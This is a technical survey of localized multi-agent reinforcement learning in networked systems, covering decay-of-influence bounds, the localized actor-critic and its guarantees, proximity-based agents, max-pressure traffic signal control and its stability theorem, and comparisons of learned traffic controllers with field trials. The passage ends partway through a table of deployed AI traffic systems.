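In a large network where each agent directly affects only its neighbours, an agent can learn from what happens within a few steps of it and ignore the rest. This is a middle course between a central critic, which needs the joint state, and an independent learner, which uses only its own state. How well this works depends on how quickly influence fades with distance.

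### Influence travels one hop per step

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, place the agents on a graph and write $N_i$ for agent $i$ together with its neighbours. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states in $N_i$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^n P_i\big(s_i'\mid s_{N_i},a_i\big),\qquad r(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i(s_i,a_i).$$

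This is a factored model with a sparse dependency graph. Each agent follows a memoryless local policy. The results also hold, with small changes, if neighbours' actions affect an agent's transitions and reward.

Let $Q_i$ be the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s own rewards, given the present joint state and action. Suppose two joint states differ only in agents more than $k$ hops from $i$. The difference needs at least $k+1$ steps to reach $i$, so agent $i$'s expected rewards are the same in both cases until then. If the rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, the two values of $Q_i$ differ by at most

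$$\sum_{t\ge k+1}\gamma^t\,\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}.$$

The $(c,\rho)$ exponential decay property generalizes this statement. It holds if, for every agent $i$, every joint policy of this kind and every $k$, changing the states and actions of agents more than $k$ hops from agent $i$ changes $Q_i$ by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, with $\rho<1$. With discounting, it therefore always holds for $\rho=\gamma$. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) extends this to policies that also use the neighbours' states.

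At $\rho=\gamma$ the property is weak. $Q_i$ can vary by up to $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, and the error bound is $\gamma^{k+1}$ times that range. Reducing the bound to 10% of the range requires $k=21$ at $\gamma=0.9$, which is longer than a line of 20 agents, and $k=229$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

Without discounting, the property can fail altogether. Suppose each agent on a line holds one bit and copies its left neighbour's bit at every step, while the first agent's bit flips with probability 0.01. An agent earns 1 whenever its bit is 1. If the first agent's bit is now 1 instead of 0, the second agent's expected total reward is 50 higher. The twentieth agent's is also 50 higher, although the effect reaches it 18 steps later.

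### When influence fades along the way

Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, give a condition under which influence does weaken. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change, in this measure, that a change in agent $j$'s state alone can make to the distribution of agent $i$'s next state. $C_{ii}$ covers changes in agent $i$'s own state and action. If

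$$\sum_{j} C_{ij}\le\rho<1\quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

then the exponential decay property holds with $c=\bar r/(1-\rho)$, even for the long-run average reward.

To see why, start the system twice, with the same states and actions within $k$ hops of agent $i$ and different ones beyond. Let $u_j(t)$ be an upper limit on how far apart the two distributions of agent $j$'s state and action are after $t$ steps. At the start it is 0 within $k$ hops and 1 beyond. At each step

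$$u_i(t+1)\le\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_j(t),$$

and since the coefficients sum to at most $\rho$, the largest $u_j$ shrinks by at least that factor. The difference reaches agent $i$ only at step $k+1$, by which time it is at most $\rho^{k+1}$. Adding up the later steps gives $\bar r\rho^{k+1}/(1-\rho)$. With discounting as well, the rate improves to $\gamma\rho$.

Take a line of 20 agents with 10 local states and 2 actions each, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\rho=0.5$. This would hold if an agent's own state and action could shift its next state by at most 0.3 and each neighbour's state by at most 0.1. Under the average-reward criterion, no two values of $Q_i$ can then differ by more than 2. An agent in the middle of the line that keeps a table for its $k$-hop neighbourhood has these errors and costs, at 8 bytes per entry:

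| $k$ | Agents in the table | Largest error | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 160 bytes |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 8,000 | 64 kB |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 3.2 million | 26 MB |
| 3 | 7 | 0.125 | 1.28 billion | 10 GB |
| 4 | 9 | 0.0625 | 512 billion | 4.1 TB |

Each extra hop halves the error and multiplies the size of the table by 400. The table is far smaller than one for the joint state and action, which has $10^{26}$ entries, but in practice it is limited to two or three hops. On a square grid even two hops are too many, because 13 agents lie within that distance and the table would need about $8\times10^{16}$ entries.

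### Truncated Q-functions and the localized actor-critic

The smaller table holds a truncated Q-function $\hat Q_i$, which depends only on the states and actions of agents within $k$ hops of agent $i$. Each entry is a weighted average of $Q_i$ over the possible states and actions of the distant agents. Under the decay property, any choice of weights gives an error of at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, because the values being averaged differ by no more than that.

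Qu and colleagues use these tables in an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates values and an actor adjusts the policy. One round goes as follows.

1. The agents hold their policies fixed and run the system for $T$ steps. Each acts on its own local state.
2. At every step, each agent learns the states and actions of the agents within $k$ hops. It moves one table entry, the one for the previous local situation, towards $r_i+\gamma\hat Q_i$, where $\hat Q_i$ is the entry for the new situation.
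3. After the run, each agent collects the table values of all agents within $k$ hops and estimates its gradient as
$$\hat g_i=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\;\frac1n\sum_{j\in N_i^k}\hat Q_j(t),$$
where $N_i^k$ is the set of agents within $k$ hops and $\hat Q_j(t)$ is agent $j$'s entry for step $t$.
4. Each agent takes a small step along $\hat g_i$, and the next round begins.

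Agent $i$ can leave out the tables of agents further away because those tables do not depend on its action $a_i$, so they contribute zero to its gradient on average. After training, the agents no longer need to communicate.

With $k=0$ the method needs no communication, and Qu and colleagues equate it with independent learning. But each agent then learns from its own reward $r_i$ instead of the team's, so it ignores any harm it does to its neighbours. From $k=1$ on, each agent takes into account its effect on its neighbours.

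### What the theorem guarantees

Qu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared size of the team's gradient over $M$ rounds is at most a term that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt M$ plus

$$\frac{12\,L^2\,c\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^5}\,\rho^{k+1},$$

where $L$ limits the size of $\nabla\log\pi$. So the method gets close to a stationary point, and closer for larger $k$. The number of rounds does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The runs within a round do get longer, because the agents must visit every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood.

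The constant is very large. No gradient in this model can exceed $L\bar r/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the extra term is informative only when it is below the square of that bound. At $\gamma=\rho=0.9$, this requires $k=67$. If influence also halves at each step, so that the rate is 0.45, it requires $k=6$, and the table for agents on a line would have $8\times10^{16}$ entries. Qu and colleagues used $k=1$ in their wireless experiment with 25 users on a grid. The theorem explains why a small neighbourhood might be enough, but evidence that it is enough has to come from experiments.

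Better constants would still not lead to the best policy. Qu and colleagues show this with graph colouring. Each agent picks a colour at every step without regard to its state, and earns 1 if its colour differed from all its neighbours' colours. The best average reward is 1 exactly when a proper colouring exists, which is NP-hard to decide for three or more colours. They conclude that the decay property cannot hold in general for average rewards. The copying line shows that this is right, but the colouring network does not, because each agent's reward there depends only on recent choices within one hop. The decay property therefore holds in that network and the $k=1$ table is exact, yet finding the best policy is still NP-hard. Fading influence reduces the computation needed to estimate the gradient, but it does not remove poor local optima.

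### Larger neighbourhoods need more features

Since tables grow so quickly, Zhang and colleagues replace each one with a weighted sum of $d$ features of the neighbourhood. The critic's error then has two parts:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\underbrace{O(c\,\rho^{k+1})}_{\text{localization}}\;+\;\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\text{FA}}}_{\text{function approximation}}.$$

Ignoring distant agents causes localization error, which shrinks as $k$ grows. Approximating a large table with $d$ numbers causes function-approximation error, which may grow with $k$ when $d$ is fixed. In the convergence theorem for the average reward, the squares of both errors remain no matter how long training runs.

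They illustrate the trade-off with a network of maintenance units. Each unit is healthy or not, chooses whether to intervene, and remembers its last action. It earns reward for healthy operation and loses reward for intervening, and its health also depends on the health and last actions of adjacent units. The networks were paths of 8 to 64 units and square grids of 9 to 64, with 3,000 training steps per run.

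| Network | Critic | Reward per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Path | $k=1$, 16 features | 0.676 |
| Path | $k=3$, 16 features | 0.392 |
| Path | any $k\ge1$, 32 features | about 0.676 |
| Path | full table, best case | 0.369 |
| Grid | $k=2$ or $3$, 16 features | about 0.058 |
| Grid | any $k\ge1$, 64 features | about 0.676 |
| Grid | full table | about 0.058 |

With 16 features, units performed much worse when they observed a larger neighbourhood. The full table has no function-approximation error, but it also learned poorly, probably because it had too little data. Each unit has 8 combinations of state and action, so a three-hop table on a path, which covers 7 units, has $8^7$ (about 2 million) entries to fill from 3,000 steps. No setting with $k>1$ beat $k=1$, so the experiment shows that a larger neighbourhood can hurt performance but not that it can help.

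### The entropy remedy

Zhang and colleagues also look for a way past the poor stationary points that they found in their one-state and hidden-state examples. They reward the agents for acting randomly, and maximize

$$J(\theta)+\iota\sum_i\sum_{s_i}\omega_i(s_i)\,h\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_i)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is 0 if it always takes the same action and $\ln 2$ if it chooses between two with equal probability. The weights $\omega_i$ are fixed in advance and sum to 1 for each agent, and $\iota$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus adds downward curvature to the objective everywhere. If $\iota$ times the smallest weight exceeds an upper bound on the upward curvature of $J$, the objective has only one peak, and the algorithm converges to it apart from the errors already described. The theorem also assumes that the probability of each action never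 falls below a fixed positive minimum during training.

That peak belongs to the changed objective, and the difference can be large. In the one-state game, where the best possible reward is 2, the two agents play $a$ equally often at the peak:

| $\iota$ | Probability of $a$ | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.998 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The trap at $(b,b)$ disappears once $\iota$ passes about 0.32, and the agents then lose almost nothing. The theorem requires $\iota$ to be above 1.5 in this game, because its proof uses only part of the entropy's curvature. When $\iota$ is that large, the agents earn less than the 1 they would have earned in the trap.

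The requirement is harder to meet in larger problems. With 10 local states, the smallest weight is at most 0.1, so $\iota$ has to be at least ten times the limit on the curvature of $J$. Zhang and colleagues call the method "a remedy rather than a universal fix". Their theorem does not cover a weak bonus, though one may well help, as it does in the game.

### Agents that interact only when they are near

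The neighbours of a robot or vehicle change as it moves, unlike those of an agent in a fixed network. DeWeese and Qu (2024) model this case in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*. Each agent has a position, moves at most a distance of 1 per step, and does not affect the others' movements. Two agents affect each other's rewards, for instance through a collision penalty, only when they are within a distance $\mathcal R$. Agents can communicate directly within a larger distance $\mathcal V$, or through a chain of other agents, and each connected group acts as one controller.

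Two agents in different groups are more than $\mathcal V$ apart, and the gap closes by at most 2 per step. They therefore cannot affect each other's rewards for the next

$$c=\Big\lfloor\frac{\mathcal V-\mathcal R}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

steps. With $\mathcal R=1$ and $\mathcal V=11$, every group has five steps in which it can safely plan as if it were alone.

One of their three policies does just this. At each step, every group computes the best plan for the next $c$ steps, takes its first action and then plans again. If $\tilde r$ is the largest size of the team's reward in one step, the loss compared with a central controller that sees everyone is at most

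$$\frac{2\,\gamma^{c+1}}{1-\gamma}\,\tilde r .$$

Unlike the guarantee for the localized actor-critic, this one concerns the return itself. DeWeese and Qu also construct a case in which every policy of this group-based kind loses at least $\tfrac12\gamma^{c+2}\tilde r/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the upper and lower bounds on the loss differ by a factor of about 4.4, so no policy of this kind could have a much better general guarantee. However, the guarantee improves slowly as agents see further. The returns of any two policies differ by at most $2\tilde r/(1-\gamma)$, and at this $\gamma$ agents must see 42 units further than they interact to bring the upper bound below 10% of that.

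The groups also have to stay small, because a group's planning problem grows exponentially with the number of agents in it. If all the agents crowd together, they form one group, and the problem is again the full centralized one. The method requires a known model, and DeWeese and Qu leave learning to later work.

When visibility is short, the 2024 policies often get stuck in simulation because agents forget each other as soon as they lose contact. In *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, DeWeese and Qu (2025) let each group use past sightings to estimate where the missing agents are, and plan with those estimates. If movement is deterministic and all agents start in view, the estimates are always right, and the return approaches that of a fully informed team as the planning radius and horizon grow. In most of their 11 grid-world simulations, the policies with memory did better than two of the older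 policies. DeWeese and Qu also allow agents to affect each other's movements at close range, so a collision can stop both. The general error bound still shrinks at the same rate as visibility grows, but its constant is much larger. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is informative only if visibility exceeds the interaction distance by about 76, even in the version with independent movement.

### Systems that violate weak influence

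The condition $\sum_j C_{ij}<1$ is stricter than it looks, because the sum includes the agent's influence on itself. In the wireless network on which Qu and colleagues tested their algorithm, users hold packets with deadlines and compete for access points. A user who holds a packet with two steps left and does not send it is certain to hold it at the next step. So $C_{ii}=1$, and the condition fails whatever the neighbours' influence. It also fails for any queue too long to clear in one step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and influence may still fade in the wireless network because packets expire.

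Epidemics are a more serious case. In the model of Qu and colleagues, an infected node recovers with probability $\delta$ per step, and each infected neighbour infects a healthy node with probability $\beta$. The node's own state contributes $1-\delta$ to the sum, and each of its $d$ neighbours contributes $\beta$. For $\delta$ up to 1/2, the condition therefore reduces to

$$d\,\beta<\delta .$$

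An infection lasts $1/\delta$ steps on average, so $d\beta/\delta$ is roughly the number of neighbours that one infected node infects. With four neighbours, $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.02$, the sum is 0.98, and the theorem guarantees only that influence fades by 2% per step. With $\beta=0.05$ the sum is 1.1, and the theorem no longer applies. Because the condition has to hold for every policy, $\beta$ is the infection rate under the weakest control measure. The theorem therefore covers only outbreaks that would die out by themselves, not those that need controlling.

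Qu and colleagues also checked the property numerically on 100 random lines of ten agents, each with two states and three actions, and found that it holds widely. But they drew the transition probabilities uniformly at random, which rarely produces agents that copy a neighbour or keep their state for long.

The approach also fails when every agent is linked to one central agent, because all the others are then within two hops of each other and the central agent's one-hop table covers the whole team. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies such a system with many interchangeable local agents. The central agent observes a random sample of $k$ local agents at each step, and the central and local agents take turns improving their policies. The method reaches a Nash point up to an error of order $1/\sqrt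 k$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes four times the sample. As with the localized actor-critic, the Nash point it reaches can be a poor one.

For irregular or densely coupled networks, Syed and Bai's exact backward trace does not need to assume that influence fades with distance. When the trace reaches nearly the whole team, they cut it off after a few steps. In their experiments with many agents, learning was faster with the shortened trace than with the exact one, but they have no theorem that bounds what the shortened trace leaves out.

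## Traffic signals

Cars released at one junction directly affect only the next few junctions, but a queue too long to clear in one green light violates the condition under which a junction's influence provably fades with distance. If every junction follows a simple rule from traffic engineering that compares the queues on adjacent roads, all queues are guaranteed to stay bounded whenever any controller could keep them bounded. This guarantee does not cover total delay, which the controllers in the team problem are meant to minimize.

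### A road network as a team problem

Each agent controls the signals of one junction. A movement $(l,m)$ is the stream of cars that arrive on road $l$ and leave on road $m$. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light together, and the agent's action is its choice of phase for the next step.

The agent's local state must contain everything about the junction that helps to predict the next step:

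- the number of cars waiting for each movement, because cars turning left and cars going straight on may need different phases
- the cars still driving towards the junction and their distance from it, because they will soon join a queue
- the current phase and how long it has been green, because yellow lights and minimum green times restrict the next choice
- how long every other phase has been red, if the rules limit that time

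A car between two junctions belongs to the local state of the junction ahead of it. The time of day and overall demand are part of the shared component.

Each junction's next state depends on its upstream and downstream neighbours. The upstream neighbours' queues and phases determine how many cars arrive, and the downstream neighbours' states determine whether there is room for cars to leave. The transition probability still splits into one factor per junction if a green light always discharges a known number of cars and only their later turns are random. It does not split this way if the number discharged is random, because every car that leaves one queue joins another, which links the next states of the two neighbours, like those of the robots that push a crate from opposite sides.

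The shared reward is minus the total delay. If every car either drives at full speed or stands still, the delay added each second equals the number of cars standing still. The reward is then minus the sum of all queues, including the cars waiting to enter the network. Each term depends on one junction's state, so the rewards are independent and the junctions are coupled only through the transitions. Problems with this structure are NEXP-complete in general. Real controllers often observe less than the model assumes, because their detectors cover only the last stretch of road before the stop line. An agent then cannot fully observe its own local state, and the problem is a Dec-POMDP.

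### Max pressure control

The max-pressure rule comes from radio networks, where Tassiulas and Ephremides used it in 1992 to choose which links should transmit. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026), two groups independently adapted it to traffic. One version appeared in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), and Varaiya published the now standard one in 2013.

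Let $x_{lm}(t)$ be the number of cars waiting for movement $(l,m)$, and $c_{lm}$ the number that can cross during one step of green. Let $S_{lm}(t)$ be 1 if the movement has green and 0 otherwise. The number of cars that cross is

$$y_{lm}(t)=\min\big(c_{lm}S_{lm}(t),\;x_{lm}(t)\big),$$

and the queue changes to

$$x_{lm}(t+1)=x_{lm}(t)-y_{lm}(t)+R_{lm}(t+1)\sum_k y_{kl}(t),$$

where $R_{lm}$ is the share of the cars arriving on road $l$ that want to continue to $m$. On a road that enters the network from outside, random outside arrivals replace the last term.

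The pressure of a phase $\phi$ is

$$P_\phi(t)=\sum_{(l,m)\in\phi}c_{lm}\Big(x_{lm}(t)-\sum_p r_{mp}\,x_{mp}(t)\Big),$$

where $r_{mp}$ is the average share of cars on road $m$ that continue to road $p$. The expression in brackets is the queue a car would leave minus the average queue it would join. At every step, each junction gives green to its phase with the highest pressure.

Suppose a junction has two phases and each movement can discharge 5 cars per step. Eastbound cars join a road where 14 cars are waiting to go straight on, 8 to turn left and 4 to turn right. If the shares of cars making these movements are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the weighted average queue ahead is $7+2+1=10$.

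| Movement | Queue here | Average queue ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Westbound | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Southbound | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Northbound | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The east–west phase has a pressure of $5\times(2+4)=30$ and the north–south phase $5\times(6+2)=40$, so north–south gets green. A rule based only on the junction's own queues would have chosen east–west, which has 18 cars waiting against 12, and sent five cars towards a road that is already congested. If the junction to the north releases 4 cars in the same step and half of them go straight on, the southbound queue becomes $7-5+2=4$.

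### The stability theorem

Demand is feasible if some division of the green time gives every movement more capacity than it has traffic. Suppose the busiest east–west movement at this junction receives 3 cars per step and the busiest north–south movement 1.5. They need green for 60% and 30% of the time, leaving 10% spare. A fixed plan that divides the time equally fails, because the east–west queue then grows by half a car per step. If the north–south traffic rises to 2.5 cars per step, the two movements together need green for 110% of the time, so no controller can keep both queues from growing.

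Varaiya proved that max pressure stabilizes the network for every feasible demand, meaning that the long-run average of the expected total queue is finite. The controllers do not need to know the demand. If the demand exceeds the network's capacity, no rule can stabilize the network, even with all the information in it.

The proof follows $V(t)$, the sum of the squares of all queues. If $c$ cars move from a queue of length $x$ to one of length $y$, then $V$ changes by

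$$(x-c)^2-x^2+(y+c)^2-y^2=-2c(x-y)+2c^2.$$

When the queues differ greatly, the first term dominates. It equals $-2$ times the movement's contribution to the pressure, so the phase with the highest pressure gives the largest immediate fall in $V$, apart from terms like $2c^2$ that do not grow with the queues. The 2012 version collects these terms into a constant built from the largest numbers of cars that can enter and leave each road in one step.

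If the demand is feasible, a controller could ignore the queues and pick phases at random in the right proportions. Every movement would have spare capacity, so long queues would shrink on average. Max pressure makes the dominant term fall at least as fast, whatever the current queues are. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(t+1)-V(t)\mid \text{queues at } t\big]\le k-\varepsilon\sqrt{V(t)}$$

for some positive constants $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Whenever $\sqrt V$ exceeds $k/\varepsilon$, $V$ falls on average. Adding up the changes over many steps, and using the fact that $V$ can't be negative, shows that the long-run average of $\sqrt V$ is at most $k/\varepsilon$. As demand approaches capacity, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero and the bound grows without limit.

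Local information is enough because the dominant term is a sum with one part per junction, and each junction's phase appears only in its own part. Controllers that each maximize their own pressure therefore also maximize the total, as a central computer would. They need no memory and no knowledge of their neighbours' rules. However, each controller must see one hop beyond its own local state, because max pressure also uses the queues on outgoing roads, which belong to the neighbours.

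### Where real roads differ from the model

The theorem assumes that cars reach the next queue within one step, that a road can hold any number of cars, and that every movement has its own queue. It also assumes that turning shares stay constant and that no time is lost when a signal changes phase.

Limited road length matters most in heavy traffic, when a full road blocks the junction behind it. Pressure compares numbers of cars, so a full road with 15 cars counts for less than a road with 20 cars and room for 60. Several versions therefore divide each queue by the road's capacity, which discourages sending cars into a full road, but the theorem does not automatically carry over to them. *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (2018) proves stability for roads of limited length, with unlimited queues only at the entrances to the network. Its rule gives more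 weight to cars near the stop line of the incoming road and near the entrance of the outgoing road. The rule needs the density of traffic along each road, but Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2025 version that estimates it from two detectors per road and keeps the stability guarantee.

Changing phase also takes time. With 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red on all sides, a change takes a third of a 15-second step. Hsieh and colleagues' 2017 rule therefore changes phase only if the highest pressure exceeds the current phase's by a given factor. If east–west already had green in the example and the factor were 1.5, north–south would need a pressure above 45, but it has only 40. The factor shrinks towards 1 as the pressure grows, and the stability theorem still holds. Other versions keep the phases in a fixed order, as drivers expect, but the best-known one with an adjustable cycle length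 stabilizes a smaller set of demands.

The controllers may not know the turning shares either. Varaiya proved that estimates are good enough if they converge to the true values. *Back-pressure traffic signal control with unknown routing rates* (2014) proposes a controller that needs only the total queue on each road and detectors at the stop line. However, the paper's optimality theorem is for the ordinary rule, which uses the separate queues. The theorem lets each queue have its own positive weight, so an engineer can favour some roads without losing stability.

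Al Asif and colleagues compared six versions by simulating them on the same grid of 64 junctions, with steps from 6 to 24 seconds. The position-weighted version had the lowest average delay in most cases. The best step length differed considerably between versions, and the theorem does not show how to choose it.

### Why optimal control is much harder

Finding the control policy with the best possible performance, rather than one that just keeps queues bounded, is intractable even for a single controller that sees everything. *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) studies a network of servers in which a fixed number of customers circulate. At every service completion, the controller may choose where a customer goes next and whom each free server serves. The paper proves that deciding whether some policy achieves a weighted average throughput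 of at least $K$ is EXP-complete.

The problem is in EXP because the network is an MDP with exponentially many states, and linear programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of states. A network of 20 junctions with 12 movements each and up to 20 cars per movement has more than $10^{317}$ states.

The hardness proof uses a network that simulates a computer with $n$ squares of memory. For each square, one customer is always at one of two servers, which stand for 0 and 1. Two more record the machine's internal state and read head position. A test customer repeatedly tours the network and has to wait longer if the other customers don't move as the machine's rules require. A tour also takes slightly longer whenever the machine finishes without accepting its input. The test customer's throughput therefore shows how often the machine accepts, and an optimal controller has to make the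 choices that lead to acceptance most often.

The problem remains EXP-complete with discounting, a fixed deadline or constant service times. If nothing is random, it is PSPACE-complete. The journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, extends the intractability result to several simple networks with arrivals.

These results do not prove that timing traffic signals for least delay is EXP-hard, because signals have their own restrictions and drivers choose their own routes. The hard instances also differ from easy ones by exponentially small amounts of throughput, so the proof does not rule out near-optimal control. In a closed network, queues always stay bounded because no customers arrive, so the only difficulty is finding the exact optimum. If the goal is just to keep queues bounded, a junction with four phases only has to compare four numbers at each step.

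### What bounded queues leave out

A network can be stable whether it has an average of 10 cars waiting or 1,000. At a single junction with light traffic in *LightSim* (2026), max pressure caused an average delay of 1.09 seconds, compared with 0.67 for fixed timing and none for two learned controllers. All four could serve the traffic, so max pressure's ability to stabilize heavier demand didn't help.

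Al Asif and colleagues also cite a simulation of 33 real junctions in which a version of max pressure replaced fixed timing. Total travel time fell by 8.2% when every junction used max pressure, but by 10.4% when only eight well-chosen junctions did, and by 11.4% when twenty did. If each controller's choice had been best for total delay, adding more controllers could not have increased travel time.

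The basic rule does not coordinate signals along a main road. In a green wave, each signal turns green just before a platoon of cars arrives, but the basic rule counts cars without regard to their speed. A 2025 version, C-MP, gives more weight to fast-moving cars on the incoming road and less to moving cars on the outgoing one. It produced green waves in simulation and kept the stability guarantee, with each junction still using only local traffic data.

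### How learned controllers are set up

Learned controllers usually try to reduce delay directly. With independent learning, an agent at each junction observes the queues and current phase there, chooses the next phase, and typically receives a reward for keeping its own queues short. Because this reward differs from the team's, the agents' separate gradients need not add up to the gradient of the team's reward, and an agent can increase its own reward by sending cars into a neighbour's queue.

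PressLight (2019) built pressure into the reward, so that the state of the outgoing roads counts too. CoLight (2019) learned how much weight each junction should give to its neighbours' observations, and MPLight (2020) trained one neural network for all junctions. The RESCO benchmark (2021) made it easier to compare such methods on the same simulated road networks. In the LightSim experiments, a reward based on pressure kept queues shorter than a reward based on the queues themselves, and a reward for throughput did worst.

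The theorem does not cover a learned policy that uses pressure as its reward, because such a policy need not choose the phase with the highest pressure. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) keeps the guarantee by restricting what the learned policy can decide. Two versions of max pressure score the phases, one from detector counts and the other from the travel times of connected vehicles, which report their own positions. At each step, the policy only chooses how to weight the two scores, from five options, and the junction then picks the phase with the highest combined score. Each policy receives local data, including queues, pressures, the current phase and its elapsed green time, while a central critic receives more information during training.

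Zhu and Tan prove that the queues stay bounded for every demand strictly within capacity, no matter how the weights vary between junctions and over time. Poor training can therefore lengthen delays but can't destabilize the network. Their model includes roads of limited length and a maximum red time.

They tested the method on a simulated network of 45 real junctions in Qinzhou, China, over three hours of changing demand:

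| Controller | Average delay (s) | Trips completed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Max pressure, detector counts | 193.0 | 12,536 |
| Max pressure, travel times | 178.3 | 12,558 |
| Best fixed mixture of the two | 175.2 | 12,561 |
| Learned mixture | 162.9 | 12,575 |

The learned mixture reduced delay by 15.6% compared with the first rule but raised throughput by only 0.3%, so nearly all the gain was in delay, which the theorem does not cover. The policy relied more on detector counts when queues were long and more on travel times when many connected vehicles were present. When only 10% of junctions had detectors, the delay was 177 seconds, barely lower than with travel times alone.

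### Learned controllers against max pressure and fixed timing

*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison under difficult conditions. It simulates crashes and blocked lanes on a regular grid and on a model of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, which had 4,240 scheduled trips per run. The travel times below are in seconds and include any wait to enter the network.

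| Controller | Grid, mild incidents (average of four scenarios) | Grid, severe incident | Ingolstadt | Ingolstadt, trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 293 | 349 | 333 | 3,808 |
| Max pressure | 165 | 282 | 310 | 3,753 |
| Independent Q-learning | 169 | 573 | 308 | 3,802 |
| Independent PPO | 164 | 341 | 323 | 3,799 |
| MPLight | 162 | 233 | 340 | 3,701 |
| FMA2C (regional managers guide junctions) | 216 | 277 | 313 | 3,856 |
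| CoSLight (junctions choose partners) | 192 | 265 | 477 | 3,432 |
| Network-wide predictive control | 141 | 208 | 233 | 3,958 |

In three of the four mild scenarios on the grid, both independent learners were faster than max pressure. In the fourth, both were slower, and independent Q-learning was 56 seconds slower, enough to make it slower on average across the four. It was also the worst controller in the severe incident, probably in part because this version had trained without incidents. MPLight, the only learner on the grid that had trained with incidents, did better than max pressure there. On Ingolstadt, no learned policy clearly beat max pressure on travel time, and coordinated learners were not consistently better than independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained each method only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

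The predictive controller in the last row is a central program that uses a learned model of the whole network to predict the effects of different phase sequences. It improves the junctions' plans one at a time while holding the others fixed, so, as with the team games, it can stop at a plan that no change at a single junction would improve. It replans every 10 seconds, and on fast settings planning took 6.5 seconds on average for Ingolstadt.

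The same experiment tests how much an incomplete local state hurts performance. Many lanes in Ingolstadt begin only a short distance before the stop line, and the standard detectors miss the cars queuing farther back. Max pressure left an average of 193 cars per run waiting outside the network. When Nguyen and colleagues added counts of the hidden cars, this fell to 15, and the average travel time fell from 310 to 268 seconds. Without these counts, the predictive controller was hardly better than max pressure, at 306 seconds, but adding them cut its average to 233 seconds.

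Information about the whole network therefore helped little until the controllers could measure their own queues. When both had the same measurements, the predictive controller beat max pressure by 35 seconds, or 13%. Central planning doesn't explain all of this gap, because the two controllers also have different goals and time horizons.

Studies that use conventional signals as the baseline tend to report larger gains. One common baseline is the actuated signal, which keeps the light green while cars keep arriving. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the average delay in medium traffic was 27.2 seconds per vehicle with a PPO controller, compared with 41.5 with actuated signals and 50.7 with fixed-time signals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less delay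 than an optimized actuated signal at one junction.

*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares multi-agent PPO with the signal plans actually in use, in a simulation of a seven-junction corridor. With PPO, travel time was 24% lower eastbound but about the same westbound, the peak direction, which the existing plans already favoured. US DOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarizes a test in which a learned controller that took account of congestion several roads upstream reduced total time spent by up to 19% compared with the city's plan.

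### Field trials

Most trials on real streets have been small, and few have tested the standard max pressure rule. Al Asif and colleagues describe three trials of related controllers. At one junction in Jerusalem, a version based on travel times reduced travel times by about 4% compared with the earlier fixed timing. At seven junctions in India and Indonesia, a delay-based controller that ignored the roads downstream reduced delay on individual approaches by at most 12–30%. At a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, another version produced shorter queues than the existing actuated signal.

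Nobody in the United States had tried max pressure on actual signals by October 2024, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024). The researchers instead connected a real signal controller to simulated traffic. *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing*, from the University of Minnesota's CTS, explains that they wanted to check that the algorithm could work safely with the county's equipment before any street test.

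SURTRAC, a different decentralized system developed by Carnegie Mellon University, was in use on city streets much earlier. It plans signals in real time without learning a policy. US DOT's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013) reports that SURTRAC improved average travel time, speed, stops and waiting time by more than 25% on twelve routes in Pittsburgh.

Newer AI systems are already in daily use, though not all of them are decentralized or use reinforcement learning:

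| Place or system | Scale | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-R1, a small language model trained with reinforcement learning | Signals used by over 55,000 drivers a day | Average queues down more than 5% |
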